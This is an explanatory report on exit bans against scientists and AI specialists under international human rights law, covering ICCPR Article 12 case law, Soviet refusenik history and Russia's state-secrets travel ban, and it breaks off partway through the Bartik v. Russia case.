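# Exit bans on strategic technologists and the human right to leave one's country

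## The right to leave a country and the conditions for restricting it

An exit ban is an official decision that bars a person from leaving a country. Governments impose exit bans on criminal suspects and on people who owe military service. Some also impose them on strategic technologists, meaning scientists, engineers and company founders whose knowledge or skill the state considers important to its security or industry. A recent case involves Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two Singapore-based founders of the AI start-up Manus, which the American company Meta bought in 2025 for $2 billion. In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned them to Beijing, questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

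An exit ban conflicts with the right to leave, which is everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own, temporarily or permanently. Most states have accepted this right by treaty, but it can be restricted for certain reasons. One of these is national security, which governments usually cite when they stop an engineer from leaving. Most of the legal argument is therefore about the conditions attached to that exception. The same conditions would apply to a democracy that joined an AI development treaty (an agreement to ban or cap the development of advanced AI) and then wanted to stop its AI experts from leaving.

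### The text of the right

The United Nations General Assembly set out the right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Article 13(2), which San Francisco State University's *principal human rights treaties and conventions* reproduces, says that people may leave any country, even their own, and may go back to their own country afterwards. The Declaration is a resolution and does not bind states as a treaty does. The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, made the right binding.

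Article 12 of the ICCPR has four paragraphs. The first protects movement and choice of residence within a country. The second protects the right to leave: "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." Under the third, a state may restrict either freedom only if the restriction is "provided by law"; is "necessary to protect" national security, public order, public health, morals, or the rights and freedoms of others; and is "consistent with the other rights recognized in the present Covenant". The fourth protects the right to return: "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of the right to enter his own country."

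The second paragraph of Article 12 gives the right to leave a country to "everyone", citizen or not. A French researcher employed in California has the same right to leave the United States as an American colleague, so a government that barred only foreign staff from leaving would need the same justification as one that barred its own citizens.

### The test for a restriction

The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the ICCPR and decides individual complaints under it, gave its fullest account of Article 12 in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). Under paragraph 8, the right to leave does not depend on why a person wants to go or how long they mean to stay away. It covers both travel and permanent emigration, and it includes the choice of destination. A state that lets a physicist attend conferences but not emigrate, or lets the physicist visit only friendly countries,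 is restricting the right and has to justify doing so.

The right also includes the documents needed to use it. A state can keep its citizens from travelling by denying them a passport, even when they are already abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee had already settled this in *Lichtensztejn v. Uruguay* (1983). Samuel Lichtensztejn, a Uruguayan living in Mexico, applied for a new passport when his old one expired, and the consulate refused on orders from its superiors without giving a substantive reason. The Committee found a violation, even though he was already outside Uruguay and Mexico had issued him a substitute travel document.

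A restriction must meet several requirements, the first of which is a legal basis. A law must state precisely the conditions under which people may be stopped from leaving, and it may not give officials "unfettered discretion". An unpublished instruction to border guards would fail this requirement, however good its purpose.

A restriction must also serve one of the aims listed in Article 12(3), and economic need is not among them. A government that wants to keep its chip engineers because domestic industry is short of them must therefore show that their departure would endanger national security or public order.

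A restriction must have a proper aim and also be necessary, which the Committee reads as a test of proportionality. The restriction must be suited to its protective purpose, be the least intrusive instrument that might achieve the result, and be proportionate to the interest at stake. Suppose a state forbids a chip designer to travel in order to keep a manufacturing process secret. The ban must be able to keep the secret, which is doubtful if the designer could explain the process over an encrypted call from home. The state must also explain why a milder measure would not work, such as a secrecy undertaking backed by criminal penalties or a rule against working for foreign competitors. Finally, the secrecy must be important enough to justify the harm to the designer, who may have a family abroad. The requirement to use the mildest workable measure looks the hardest for a state to meet, since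 most governments that hold secrets already punish people for disclosing them.

The restriction must respect the other rights in the ICCPR, including equality. The Committee said that restrictions that distinguish by race, religion, political opinion or national origin are a clear violation, so a ban applied only to researchers of one ethnic background would be unlawful even if each of them held sensitive knowledge. Officials must also give reasons and decide quickly, and under Article 2(3) of the ICCPR the state must provide an effective remedy through a competent authority.

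All of this rests on a more general principle that restrictions may not "impair the essence of the right" and that the relation between norm and exception "must not be reversed". Freedom to leave therefore has to remain the rule, and the state must justify any restriction without requiring travellers to justify their departure.

In paragraph 16 the Committee applied the test to state secrets, the reason governments most often give for stopping a technologist from leaving. A state does not meet the requirements if it stops someone "merely on the ground" that the person holds state secrets. Access to classified information can be the start of a justification, but the state would also have to show what the person knows, why departure would expose it, and why no lesser measure would protect it. The Committee did not declare every ban on a secret-holder unlawful, but it gave no example of one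 that would meet the test. Its two examples of restrictions that could meet it, limits on entering military zones and on settling in the areas of indigenous or minority communities, both concern movement inside a country.

General comments carry weight because they are the Committee's interpretation of the treaty, which states set it up to supervise, but they are not part of the treaty and a government may dispute them. The Committee's decisions on complaints show how it applies the test to people who have been prevented from leaving.

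### How the Committee has applied the test

In late May 2006 a public gas company in Uzbekistan sent its manager, Zafar Batyrov, to Ashgabat in neighbouring Turkmenistan to negotiate gas transport. According to his family, he passed the border controls in both directions without incident, and the talks ended with a signed protocol. In August the authorities arrested him for crossing with an expired exit visa and without the consent of two senior officials. A court convicted him of illegal travel abroad and of tax and abuse-of-office offences, and sentenced him to five years in prison. His daughter complained to the Committee, arguing among other things that a business trip threatened none of the interests listed in Article 12(3).

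In Batyrov v. Uzbekistan (*Communication No. 1585/2007*, 2009), the UN Human Rights Committee found a violation of Article 12 solely because the state had supplied nothing to show that the restriction was necessary or proportionate. Uzbekistan had replied that its courts had established Batyrov's guilt on the evidence, which did not address either requirement. The Committee called for compensation and told Uzbekistan to amend its exit legislation. Governments therefore bear the burden of proof, and showing that a traveller broke the exit rules does not help them if they cannot justify the rules.

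The UN Human Rights Committee reached the same conclusion in *Communication No. 3285/2019* (2022), a case from Turkmenistan. In September 2002, police and security officials questioned a married couple, Rashid Ruzimatov and Irina Kakabaeva, about their son-in-law, whom the state was prosecuting over an illegal transfer of money from the central bank. Ruzimatov learned of the exit ban in February 2003, when passport control officers at Ashgabat airport stopped him from boarding a plane to Russia. Requests to visit a sick father, and later to attend his funeral, failed. The couple's son, who had lived in Russia since 2002, came to visit in 2014, and the border authorities would not let him go back.

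The family sent some 40 appeals to state bodies between 2003 and 2017. The migration service answered that unnamed "relevant authorities" had kept the ban in force. A court dismissed the family's suit because the migration service had not issued the ban, but did not identify the agency that had. The family did not learn until December 2017, from an ombudsman, that it was the National Security Committee, and they were still given no reason. Turkmenistan never replied to the Human Rights Committee's three requests for information. The Human Rights Committee found a violation of Article 12, stressing that the authorities had left the family without an explanation for more than fifteen years. It also found a violation of the right to family life, because no one had tried to weigh the family's separation and medical needs against the undisclosed security concern.

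Both decisions are weaker precedents than they first appear, because the Committee had no security argument to weigh in either case. Uzbekistan did not argue the point, and Turkmenistan did not take part. The decisions do not settle how the Committee would rule if a government presented evidence about the person, the secret involved and the failure of milder measures.

A state can successfully defend a restriction on leaving if it has a recognised reason. In Peltonen v. Finland (1994), the UN Human Rights Committee, with one member dissenting, upheld Finland's refusal to issue a passport to a citizen living in Sweden who had not done military service. The Committee relied on the drafting history of Article 12, which showed that the negotiating states had agreed nobody could claim the right to leave in order to escape obligations such as national service. This reasoning applies poorly to scientists,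 even if a government argues that they owe the country something for their training, because national service is a duty fixed by law and the restriction lasts only until the person has completed it. A state could bring its case closer to Peltonen by formally conscripting its experts, but it would then also have to defend the conscription under the ICCPR's ban on forced labour, which exempts military service and work exacted in an emergency.

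In González del Río v. Peru (1992), the Committee accepted that a pending criminal case can justify keeping a person in the country. But an arrest warrant had kept González from leaving for seven years with no end in sight, and the Committee found that the delay itself made the restriction unlawful. The same reasoning applies to technologists, because a ban based on what someone knows has no natural end date unless the law sets one.

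### The forms exit control takes

The exit visa, which was at issue in Batyrov's case, is the broadest instrument for restricting departure. It is a permission to leave that a traveller must hold in addition to a passport. Where a state requires one of everyone, every departure depends on an official's consent, which is very hard to reconcile with the principle that freedom to leave is the norm.

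Control over passports achieves much the same with less administration. An official can refuse a new passport, decline to renew an old one or confiscate it. Uruguay's military government offered another exile in Mexico, Sophie Vidal Martins, a document that would let her travel to Uruguay but not leave again. The UN Human Rights Committee found a violation in her case too.

Prior approval is a narrower restriction that requires people in a certain category to get official permission before each trip abroad. It works as an exit ban whenever permission is refused. According to Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, Chinese agencies have begun to require prior approval for leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The rule restricts the right to leave even for frequent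 travellers who are never refused, because they must ask permission. The state has to justify both the requirement and each refusal.

An individual order stops one named person at the border. On paper, this is the easiest form to reconcile with the ICCPR, because the authorities can tie the order to particular facts and give it an end date. China's new border rules, in force since 15 September 2026, partly do this. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026), a citizen who commits crimes abroad that endanger national security may be banned from leaving for six months to three years after returning, and breaches of technology export rules can also lead to a ban. But the Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving the country* (2026) reports that the authorities need not notify the person if doing so could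 affect national security or an investigation. Someone who does not know of a ban, like Ruzimatov before reaching passport control, cannot contest it.

States can also obstruct departure without formally banning it. The methods the UN Human Rights Committee has listed include delaying documents unreasonably, charging excessive fees, requiring a supporting statement from an employer, restricting family members from travelling together, and harassing applicants by dismissing them from work or expelling their children from school. The employer's statement especially affects technologists, because it lets a laboratory veto the departure of a researcher it wants to keep. All of these measures must satisfy Article 12(3), whether or not the government regards them as travel restrictions.

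A state might instead let an expert leave but threaten to bar their return. The law is even stricter about this, because the list of permitted aims in Article 12(3) does not apply to the right to enter one's own country. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that there are "few, if any" circumstances in which denying entry could be reasonable, and it has said that states must not strip people of their nationality to arbitrarily prevent their return. "His own country" can extend beyond citizenship, such as to people unlawfully deprived of nationality, but it does not cover every long-term resident. In Stewart v. Canada (1996), the Committee held that an immigrant facing deportation could not claim Canada as "his own country", since Canada offered its immigrants citizenship and Stewart had either not sought it or been disqualified by a criminal record. A foreign researcher who has spent years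 at a laboratory abroad is therefore free to leave the host country but may have no right to return to it.

### Suspending the right in an emergency

In an emergency, Article 4 of the ICCPR allows a state to go beyond these ordinary restrictions through derogation, a formal and temporary suspension of some treaty rights. The emergency must be a public one that "threatens the life of the nation", and the government must have officially proclaimed it. The measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and they may not conflict with the state's other obligations under international law or discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The government must immediately notify the other parties through the UN Secretary-General, stating which provisions it has suspended and why, and again when the suspension ends.

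States can suspend Article 12 under Article 4, and some have done so. Article 4 protects only certain rights from suspension, including the right to life and the prohibitions of torture and slavery. Overheid.nl's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a Dutch government treaty record, includes two notices from Armenia in 2020. The first covered the COVID-19 state of emergency, which began in March and was renewed about every month until Armenia declared it over in September. The second followed that same month, when the government declared martial law because of fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. Ukraine has sent many notices under the martial law in force since February 2022. Pandemics and wars are the sort of event the drafters had in mind. A government that wanted to suspend the right to leave because of what its engineers might build abroad would first have to proclaim a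 comparable emergency, and then keep showing that it persisted.

### Which states the right binds

China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has not ratified it. Under general treaty law, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but it does not take on the treaty's detailed obligations. The Manus founders therefore could not bring a complaint against China before the Human Rights Committee. Critics can use the proportionality test to assess China's treatment of them, but China has not accepted the test as a rule.

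The United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992 and made no reservation to Article 12. It did declare that Articles 1 to 27 "are not self-executing", so in practice a person cannot rely on them directly in an American court unless a statute puts them into effect. A scientist whom the American government stopped from travelling would have to argue from the Constitution and from statutes. The United States still owes the obligation to other states. In the same set of declarations, which Overheid.nl reproduces, it also stated its view that governments should wherever possible refrain from restricting ICCPR rights even when the treaty permits it, and an American exit ban on AI researchers would be in tension with that view.

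The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by State parties* (2017) lists eight states with reservations on Article 12. Most matter little for technologists. Belize, for example, wanted to keep requiring tax clearance certificates from people travelling abroad. India's reservation is broader, because it applies the article only in conformity with Article 19 of its own constitution. The United Kingdom reserved the power to apply its immigration laws on departure, but only to people with no right to enter and remain in the country, so British citizens keep the full protection of Article 12(2).

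Individuals can bring complaints to the Committee only against states that have joined a further treaty, the ICCPR's Optional Protocol. Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan have joined it, so the Committee could rule against them. The United States and the United Kingdom have not, so the Committee supervises them mainly by reviewing the reports their governments submit.

In Europe, Protocol 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights also protects the right to leave, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to Russia's travel ban on holders of state secrets. Oxford University Press' *Table of ratification* lists 43 of the Convention's then 47 members as parties to Protocol 4. The United Kingdom signed the protocol but never ratified it, so a researcher at a London laboratory cannot bring a claim under it to the Court. The researcher still has the right to leave under Article 12 of the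 ICCPR, but cannot take a complaint about it to the Human Rights Committee.

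## Soviet scientists refused permission to emigrate

The Soviet Union ratified the ICCPR in 1973, but its officials kept deciding case by case who could leave. In October 1978 Yury Maximov, a Riga resident who had been trying to emigrate since 1974, quoted the ICCPR at the local visa office. The staff told him it "operates between States" and that other rules applied inside the country. When he asked for a written answer, they said someone might use it to compromise the state. The exchange appears in A Chronicle of Current Events' *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978 (51.16)* (1978), an issue of an underground human rights bulletin.

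Westerners used the word "refusenik" for a Soviet citizen, usually Jewish, who applied to emigrate and was refused. Zborovsky explains in *Who Were the Refuseniks?* that the post-war Soviet state accepted only repatriation to a national homeland and reunion with family as reasons to emigrate. Jews could use both by applying to go to Israel. Ethnic Germans and Armenians had comparable claims, but most other citizens had no realistic way to apply.

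### From invitation to dismissal

An applicant first needed a *vyzov*, an invitation from a relative in Israel. The relative had to have it certified at the Finnish embassy in Tel Aviv, which handled Soviet affairs because Israel and the Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report *Degrading Process Discourages Many Soviet Jews from Applying for Visas*. Many invitations disappeared in the post. In the Wende Museum's *Seminars*, a chapter from an activist's history of the movement, the physicist Alexander Voronel recalls that a friend sent him five, and that all five arrived only after another acquaintance obtained an Israeli state invitation for him through the Dutch embassy in Moscow.

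Applicants next needed a reference from their employer. Zborovsky found that supervisors would write one only if the applicant agreed to resign "voluntarily", so people often lost their jobs before anyone had considered their case. By May 1976 officials were asking only for a certificate from the workplace. Adult applicants also needed their parents' consent, so either parent could veto the application.

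The applicant then took the papers to OVIR, the Interior Ministry's visa office. Giving up citizenship and obtaining the visa cost 900 rubles per adult, when a young engineer earned 100 to 120 rubles a month, according to the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*. In secrecy cases, OVIR relied on reports from the applicant's workplace. In November 1978, Boris Shumilin, a deputy interior minister, met a group of women refuseniks in Moscow and declined to show them these reports. OVIR had turned down Sergei Ruzer in June of that year, but he learned only in November that the objection came from his last employer, a centre for organising labour in the chemical industry.

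OVIR usually gave vague reasons for a refusal, such as state secrets, insufficient kinship with the relative in Israel, or that departure was "not feasible". It told some applicants that they could try again in six months, others in five years, and a few that they should not bother. In May 1976 a group of refuseniks asked officials at the Communist Party's Central Committee for a law that would let people know in advance what to expect, as the pension law did. One official replied that each case depended on "the interests of the State", according to A Chronicle of Current Events' *Negotiations in Central Committee, May 1976 (40.12)* (2024). Another insisted that the government had published such a law but could not remember where. *Human Rights and State Secrecy* (Altshuler, 1996) notes, however, that the country had no law regulating departure until 1991. Soviet refusals therefore lacked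 a legal basis, the most basic requirement of Article 12(3).

Applying to emigrate usually ended a scientist's career. Some institutes dismissed applicants the same day, according to *Chemistry in Britain* (1987). Refuseniks could lose access to laboratories, computers and specialist libraries, and many lost their doctorates. Journals stopped publishing them, and the authorities sometimes forbade colleagues to cite their work. Spector recounts in *Refuseniks Celebrate New Triumphs, Face New Hurdles* that Yuri Magarshack, a theoretical physicist who had run a laboratory in Leningrad, worked as a lifeguard during his eleven years as a refusenik.

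Refuseniks took such jobs because Soviet law made unemployment a crime, called "parasitism". In January 1978 the employment bureau in Tbilisi sent one refusenik, Isai Goldstein, to an electrical research institute. The director would not hire him because the institute's research was secret. That month the police declared that Goldstein was avoiding work.

### Whom the state planned to keep

On 10 June 1968 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB (the security police), and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, sent the Central Committee a note about exit visas. According to the Wende Museum's *The Formation of a Refusenik Community*, they intended to let out only elderly people without specialised education. They made an exception for committed nationalists and "religious fanatics", whom they considered a harmful influence on those around them. Under foreign pressure the KGB gradually let other people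 go, but applicants with degrees still faced extra obstacles.

A 1973 KGB study shows that few graduates were leaving the Soviet Union. The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration* reports that about 25,500 people received visas in 1972, of whom 2,840 had higher education and 26 had doctorates. The article puts the graduates' share at 13.5 percent, but its figures give about 11. It concludes that the intelligentsia was not yet trying to leave. The regional figures partly support this, since only six in every thousand Moscow Jews had applied, while 261 in every thousand Georgian Jews had left. But screening out graduates would have produced similar numbers, and by the end of 1972 the state was also charging graduates to leave.

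On 3 August 1972, OVIR offices posted the rates for an education tax on emigrants, without an official announcement. A graduate owed between 4,500 and 12,000 rubles, depending on the type of diploma. A candidate of science, roughly equivalent to a Western PhD, owed another 5,100 rubles, and a doctor of sciences a further 6,400. The highest diploma charge alone was more than eight years' pay for a young engineer. The family of Benjamin Levich, an electrochemist, would have owed over 100,000 rubles.

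Officials presented the tax as repayment for a free education. Critics answered that graduates had already met their only legal obligation by working for three years where the state sent them, and that emigrants also forfeited pensions and property. Vladimir Mash, an economist at Moscow State University, calculated that these losses exceeded the tax.

The tax brought in little money. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed it on 20 March 1973, and the Wende Museum history reproduces part of the minutes. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, read out figures showing that 912 graduates had paid about 4.4 million rubles in 1972 and asked, "Why do we need this million?" Andropov was more worried about a brain drain. He said that doctors and engineers were leaving and added, "We are now receiving applications even from academicians." Brezhnev agreed that the state should hold on to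 academicians and mid-level specialists, and nobody in the published extracts mentions state secrets.

### How far the state-secrets ground stretched

The case of Irina Brailovsky, a mathematician, and her husband Victor, a computer scientist, shows how Soviet officials used claims of secrecy to block emigration. The Committee of Concerned Scientists' *Irina Brailovsky* (1997) reports that officials refused the family permission to leave in 1972 because Irina had supposedly learned state secrets at Moscow State University's computer centre. She repeatedly sent them evidence that she had not. Victor then applied to leave without her, taking their son Leonid, who was about to become liable for military service. Officials refused them both because of what Irina supposedly knew. After Leonid married, he applied on his own, and officials told him that Soviet policy was against dividing families.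 They all left in September 1987.

Officials did not apply the policy on families consistently. In 1975 they let Benjamin Levich's sons emigrate but kept Levich and his wife in the country. Levich had founded the field of physicochemical hydrodynamics, and his main book on it had been available in English since 1962. When he applied to leave in 1972, his university abolished his chair. In the memorial tribute *Benjamin G. Levich*, fellow scientist Acrivos calls the claim that Levich possessed state secrets a "pretext". Officials once told Levich that he would "never" leave, according to JTA's *Levich Leaves USSR Urges Efforts for Those Who Remain*, but they let him go in late 1978.

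Alexander Lerner, a specialist in control systems, had often gone abroad before he applied to emigrate in 1971. Voronel remembers him counting twenty-six trips. Lerner's supervisor told the KGB that he had no access to secrets, but officials refused him several times on the ground that he did. Early in 1987 they put him on a list of people who would never be allowed to leave. That December they telephoned to say that he could go, according to JTA's *Professor Alexander Lerner Receives Permission to Emigrate* (1987).

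Some of the people refused on security grounds had no connection with science. Karl Warmbrand, a 68-year-old in Tashkent, had never done secret work, and neither had his wife. Officials gave the dissident poet Victor Nekipelov four other reasons for refusal in less than a year, including his father's opposition and his son's military service. They then cited "security grounds" after the army had released his son.

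Sergei Polikanov, a prize-winning nuclear physicist, was allowed to emigrate within months of asking. In 1976 officials had offered him a research trip to Geneva on condition that his wife and daughter stayed behind. He refused, became a dissident, and in the summer of 1978 wrote to Brezhnev asking to emigrate. He and his family left on 10 October. His institute had deputy directors from Hungary and Poland, so his work may not have been very secret. His quick release also fits the exception in the 1968 note for people the state considered a bad influence.

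Some refuseniks certainly had worked on weapons. The KGB study lists former employees of military industry among those refused, and the Soviet military sector was enormous. But the exit ban protected secrets poorly, even when people had real ones. In 1973 Voronel and two other physicists were teaching students in Israel by telephone from Moscow, according to Physics Today's *Some Soviet physicists continue emigration effort* (1973), and foreign Nobel laureates later visited the refuseniks' own seminar. The KGB could listen in and cut the line, which it could not have done in Tel Aviv. That is a reason to watch a few people closely, but a weak reason to keep a mathematician and her whole family in the country for fifteen years.

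From 1993 a Russian government commission, which included members from the security service and the army's General Staff, heard appeals from people refused permission to leave on secrecy grounds. It overturned about 90 percent of the refusals, according to Altshuler, who helped people bring such appeals. This suggests that many refusals lacked a good basis, though the overall share may have been lower because the people who appealed probably had stronger cases.

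### How many people left, and how many the state refused

The emigration figures are fairly good because receiving countries and aid organisations counted arrivals. *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts, 2021) gives annual figures for Jews and their relatives for Israel, the United States and Germany, which the table below adds up. The last column relies mainly on Zborovsky.

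| Period | Emigrants | Average per year | Refuseniks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 80,500 | 20,100 | Numbers begin to build up |
| 1974–77 | 64,900 | 16,200 | Numbers fall from mid-decade |
| 1978–79 | 80,300 | 40,200 | Fall continues |
| 1980–81 | 31,000 | 15,500 | Steep rise begins |
| 1982–86 | 6,900 | 1,400 | Rise continues, to about 11,000 |
| 1987–88 | 27,200 | 13,600 | About 7,000 gain permission by the end of 1987 |
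| 1989–91 | 460,700 | 153,600 | Some secrecy refusals continue |

Even these totals are uncertain. For 1972, Tolts gives about 31,700 emigrants, Brezhnev gave the Politburo a figure of 28,816, and the KGB study lists 25,523 visas. The year's place in the overall pattern would be the same with any of these figures.

Refusals are much harder to count, and there seems to be no reliable annual series. In 1973 Brezhnev said that the authorities had granted 60,200 of 61,000 applications the year before. Israeli officials replied that 180,000 Soviet Jews had applied since 1968 and only 62,000 had reached Israel, according to JTA's *Israel Says Brezhnev Figures on Emigration False and Distorted*. JTA's *Brezhnev Keeps Nixon Waiting 90 Mins While Discussing Jewish Issue with Sens* (1973) reports that he also gave American senators figures for the first months of 1973. He counted 11,400 applications,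 of which 10,100 had been granted and 1,300 had been dropped because the applicants changed their minds. Those two groups account for every application, yet he also told the senators of 738 refusals. The people refused might have applied before 1973, but his figures are not a sound basis for a refusal rate.

Campaigners abroad, by contrast, exaggerated the number of refuseniks. A call to protest in 1987 spoke of more than 400,000, while the fullest list, which the Anti-Defamation League published that year, had about 11,000. Zborovsky thinks the number probably never exceeded 12,000. The exaggeration came from treating Soviet Jews in general as people the state had refused. Other campaigners counted invitations, of which about 180,000 were active according to JTA's *Jacobson Soviet Red Tape Stems Tide of Growing Jewish Emigration* (1979). Invitations indicate interest in leaving, but many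 people who received one never applied. Some must have decided not to apply because they had seen what happened to those who did, so the number of refuseniks understates how many people the system kept in.

### Why the state refused them

Historians have offered several explanations for the refusals besides the official one, secrecy. Zborovsky lists the wish to prevent a brain drain, the fear that other national groups would also apply, and the wish to show Soviet strength to the United States as the détente of the 1970s faded. Others, including the activists, add that Moscow used exit visas to bargain with Washington.

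The evidence for the brain drain is the most direct, because the leaders discussed it in private. Officials even wanted to keep farmers. In 1978 several Jewish families from a collective farm in Voronezh region went to Moscow to ask for permission to leave. Officials told them, "If you were pensioners, we would let you go", and asked who would do the work.

The evidence about other groups is less direct. By the late 1970s Germans, Baptists and Pentecostals were also applying to leave, and officials turned down about 40 Pentecostals in the port of Nakhodka because their invitations from the United States did not come from relatives. The requirement that invitations come from relatives limited who could leave, whether or not officials adopted it for that purpose.

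Bargaining explains the timing of many decisions well. While American senators were in Moscow in November 1978, Shumilin received the women refuseniks and promised one family its visas. After the senators left, he failed to receive three others he had agreed to see. But bargaining does not explain why graduates had more trouble than pensioners. Most plausibly, relations with Washington largely determined how many people left, while the wish to keep skilled workers influenced who had to stay. Secrecy was a genuine concern in some cases, but in many others it was a convenient reason to give because applicants could not see the evidence against them.

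### Whether outside pressure worked

The main American response was the Jackson-Vanik amendment, named after Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik. It denied normal tariff rates (most-favoured-nation status) and government credits to communist economies that restricted emigration. Because it wrote the freedom to emigrate into American trade law, critics could cite it as a precedent against any later American exit ban.

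The threat of the amendment quickly led Soviet officials to stop collecting the education tax. Jackson formally introduced the amendment in the Senate on 16 March 1973, the Politburo met four days later, and collection stopped on 21 March. Brezhnev had told his colleagues that the tax was damaging his policy toward the United States. He did not repeal the law, however, so the government could have revived the tax at any time.

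Jackson wanted more than the end of the tax and proposed a quota of 60,000 emigrants a year. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, tried to negotiate an informal understanding with Moscow. JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* reports that Gromyko repudiated it in a letter, which Kissinger did not mention when he testified to the Senate nearly two months later. Congress passed the amendment in December 1974, and President Gerald Ford signed it on 3 January 1975. A separate amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson capped credits at $300 million, so the Soviet Union had much less to gain by complying, and it rejected the trade agreement.

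Tolts's figures make it hard to credit the law with later emigration. About 34,800 people left in 1973, before Congress passed the law, and only 13,200 in 1975. The Forward's statement that mass emigration began after the amendment passed is therefore wrong. Blaming the amendment for the fall, as Kissinger did, is also too simple, because emigration had already dropped to 20,600 in 1974. It then reached 51,400 in 1979 and collapsed after 1980, though the same law was in force throughout. The threat of losing a trade deal ended the tax. After the deal collapsed, the law gave Washington less to bargain with, although Soviet leaders who still hoped for better terms may have had it in mind in 1979 and again under Mikhail Gorbachev.

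The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement between the Soviet Union and Western states, included commitments on human rights and family reunification. It gave refuseniks a Soviet promise to quote and Western governments a reason to raise their cases at follow-up conferences, but it had no means of enforcement. Officials could also use its emphasis on families to reject some applicants because their relatives in Israel were too distant. Soviet authorities arrested Victor Brailovsky as one follow-up conference opened in Madrid in 1980, according to Time's *Soviet Union Killing the Spirit of Helsinki*. A court later sentenced him to five years of internal exile. By 1982 annual emigration was below 3,000.

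Western scientists had a different kind of influence, because the Soviet government valued contact with them. Refusenik scientists started seminars in Moscow in 1972 to keep up with their fields. In June 1973 seven of them went on hunger strike before Brezhnev's visit to the United States, and one, Anatoly Libgober, received a visa during the strike. The authorities prevented an international symposium in 1974 by arresting its organisers and refusing visas to the foreign guests. A second symposium went ahead in 1977. Some Western scientists boycotted official exchanges after a court convicted the physicist and dissident Yuri Orlov in 1978. That year the American physicist Arno Penzias went to Moscow after collecting his Nobel Prize, gave his lecture at the refusenik seminar and declined to visit the Academy of Sciences' institutes.

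Levich's release is the best evidence that these campaigns worked. Colleagues held conferences in his honour at Oxford and in Washington, and Senator Edward Kennedy took up his case. But he left in a year when emigration was rising sharply. Lerner and the Brailovskys also had prominent supporters abroad but had to wait until 1987, and the KGB closed Lerner's seminar in 1981. Publicity seems to have helped well-known individuals and given the seminars some protection, mostly while the Soviet government wanted good relations with the West. Thousands of less famous refuseniks could not attract such attention.

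### The loosening of 1986 to 1991

Emigration was still below 1,000 in 1986, the year after Gorbachev came to power. It rose to about 8,200 in 1987 and 19,000 in 1988. People who had never done secret work benefited first. The Los Angeles Times article *Fateful Call Ends 5-Year Wait* (1987) reported that in April 1987 officials were still refusing many people who had applied in the early 1970s, usually on secrecy grounds. By the end of 1987 about 7,000 refuseniks had permission to leave, and in 1988 officials discussed legislation with ten representatives of those who remained.

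The government also began to put a time limit on secrecy. Shumilin had told the women refuseniks in 1978 that there was no maximum waiting period and never would be. Gorbachev's guidelines allowed officials to cite access to classified information as a ground for refusal for only five years. JTA's *Lurie Family Longtime Refuseniks Gets Soviet Permission to Emigrate* reports that the access at issue in the Luries' case was more than twenty years old when they received permission. Campaigners hoped this showed that officials were following the guidelines, but they also learned that Valery Zelichonok had newly been refused on state-secrets grounds.

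In May 1991 the Soviet parliament passed its first law on leaving and entering the country. Citizens no longer needed an invitation from abroad to apply for a passport. The law allowed a five-year "quarantine" for people who had worked with important secrets, and a footnote let officials extend it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Passport Denied*. The provisions came into force in Russia in January 1993, and a Russian law of 1996 kept a secrecy restriction. In February 1994 a senior visa official counted about 6,000 people in Russia whom the state had refused permission to leave on secrecy grounds. Only 180 of them had reapplied to emigrate, and the rest wanted to travel abroad temporarily.

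## Russia's travel ban on holders of state secrets at the European Court of Human Rights

Russia kept a form of the Soviet secrecy restriction after promising to give it up. In January 1996 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, was considering Russia's request to join. It recorded Russia's intention to end "with immediate effect" its restrictions on foreign travel by people aware of state secrets, apart from restrictions that member states generally accepted. Russia joined in February, and in August it passed a new law on leaving and entering the country that kept the restriction. The European Court of Human Rights has since ruled unanimously against the restriction three times.

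### The 1996 rule

Section 15 of the law lets the authorities temporarily stop a citizen from leaving Russia if the person has had access to information classified as "especially important" or "top secret" and has signed an employment contract that provides for the restriction. The ban lasts until the date in the contract, but no longer than five years after the person last had access to such information. A government commission can extend it to ten years. The State Secrets Act of 1993 also requires anyone given access to secrets to consent to partial and temporary limits on their rights, including the right to travel abroad.

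Officials enforce the ban through passports. Russians use one identity document at home and need a separate travel passport for most foreign countries. The former employer reports on what the person knew, and the passport office then refuses to issue a travel passport until the ban ends.

Unlike the refusals of the Brezhnev years, these bans had a published legal basis and a time limit, and they could be challenged in court, so the parties in Strasbourg argued mostly about whether the bans were necessary.

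### A rocket engineer and his father

Arkady Bartik, the applicant in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), started work in 1977 at Raduga, a state corporation that developed rocket and space devices. He signed secrecy undertakings in 1977, 1989 and 1994. The 1989 undertaking also mentioned a ban on travel abroad, but the 1994 one did not. He resigned on 20 August 1996, one day after the new law came into force.

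Early in 1997 Bartik's father, who lived in Germany, fell ill, and Bartik applied for a travel passport. The passport office refused to issue him one until 2001. Its one-sentence decision cited the law and a recommendation from Raduga. The appeals commission upheld the refusal without giving reasons.

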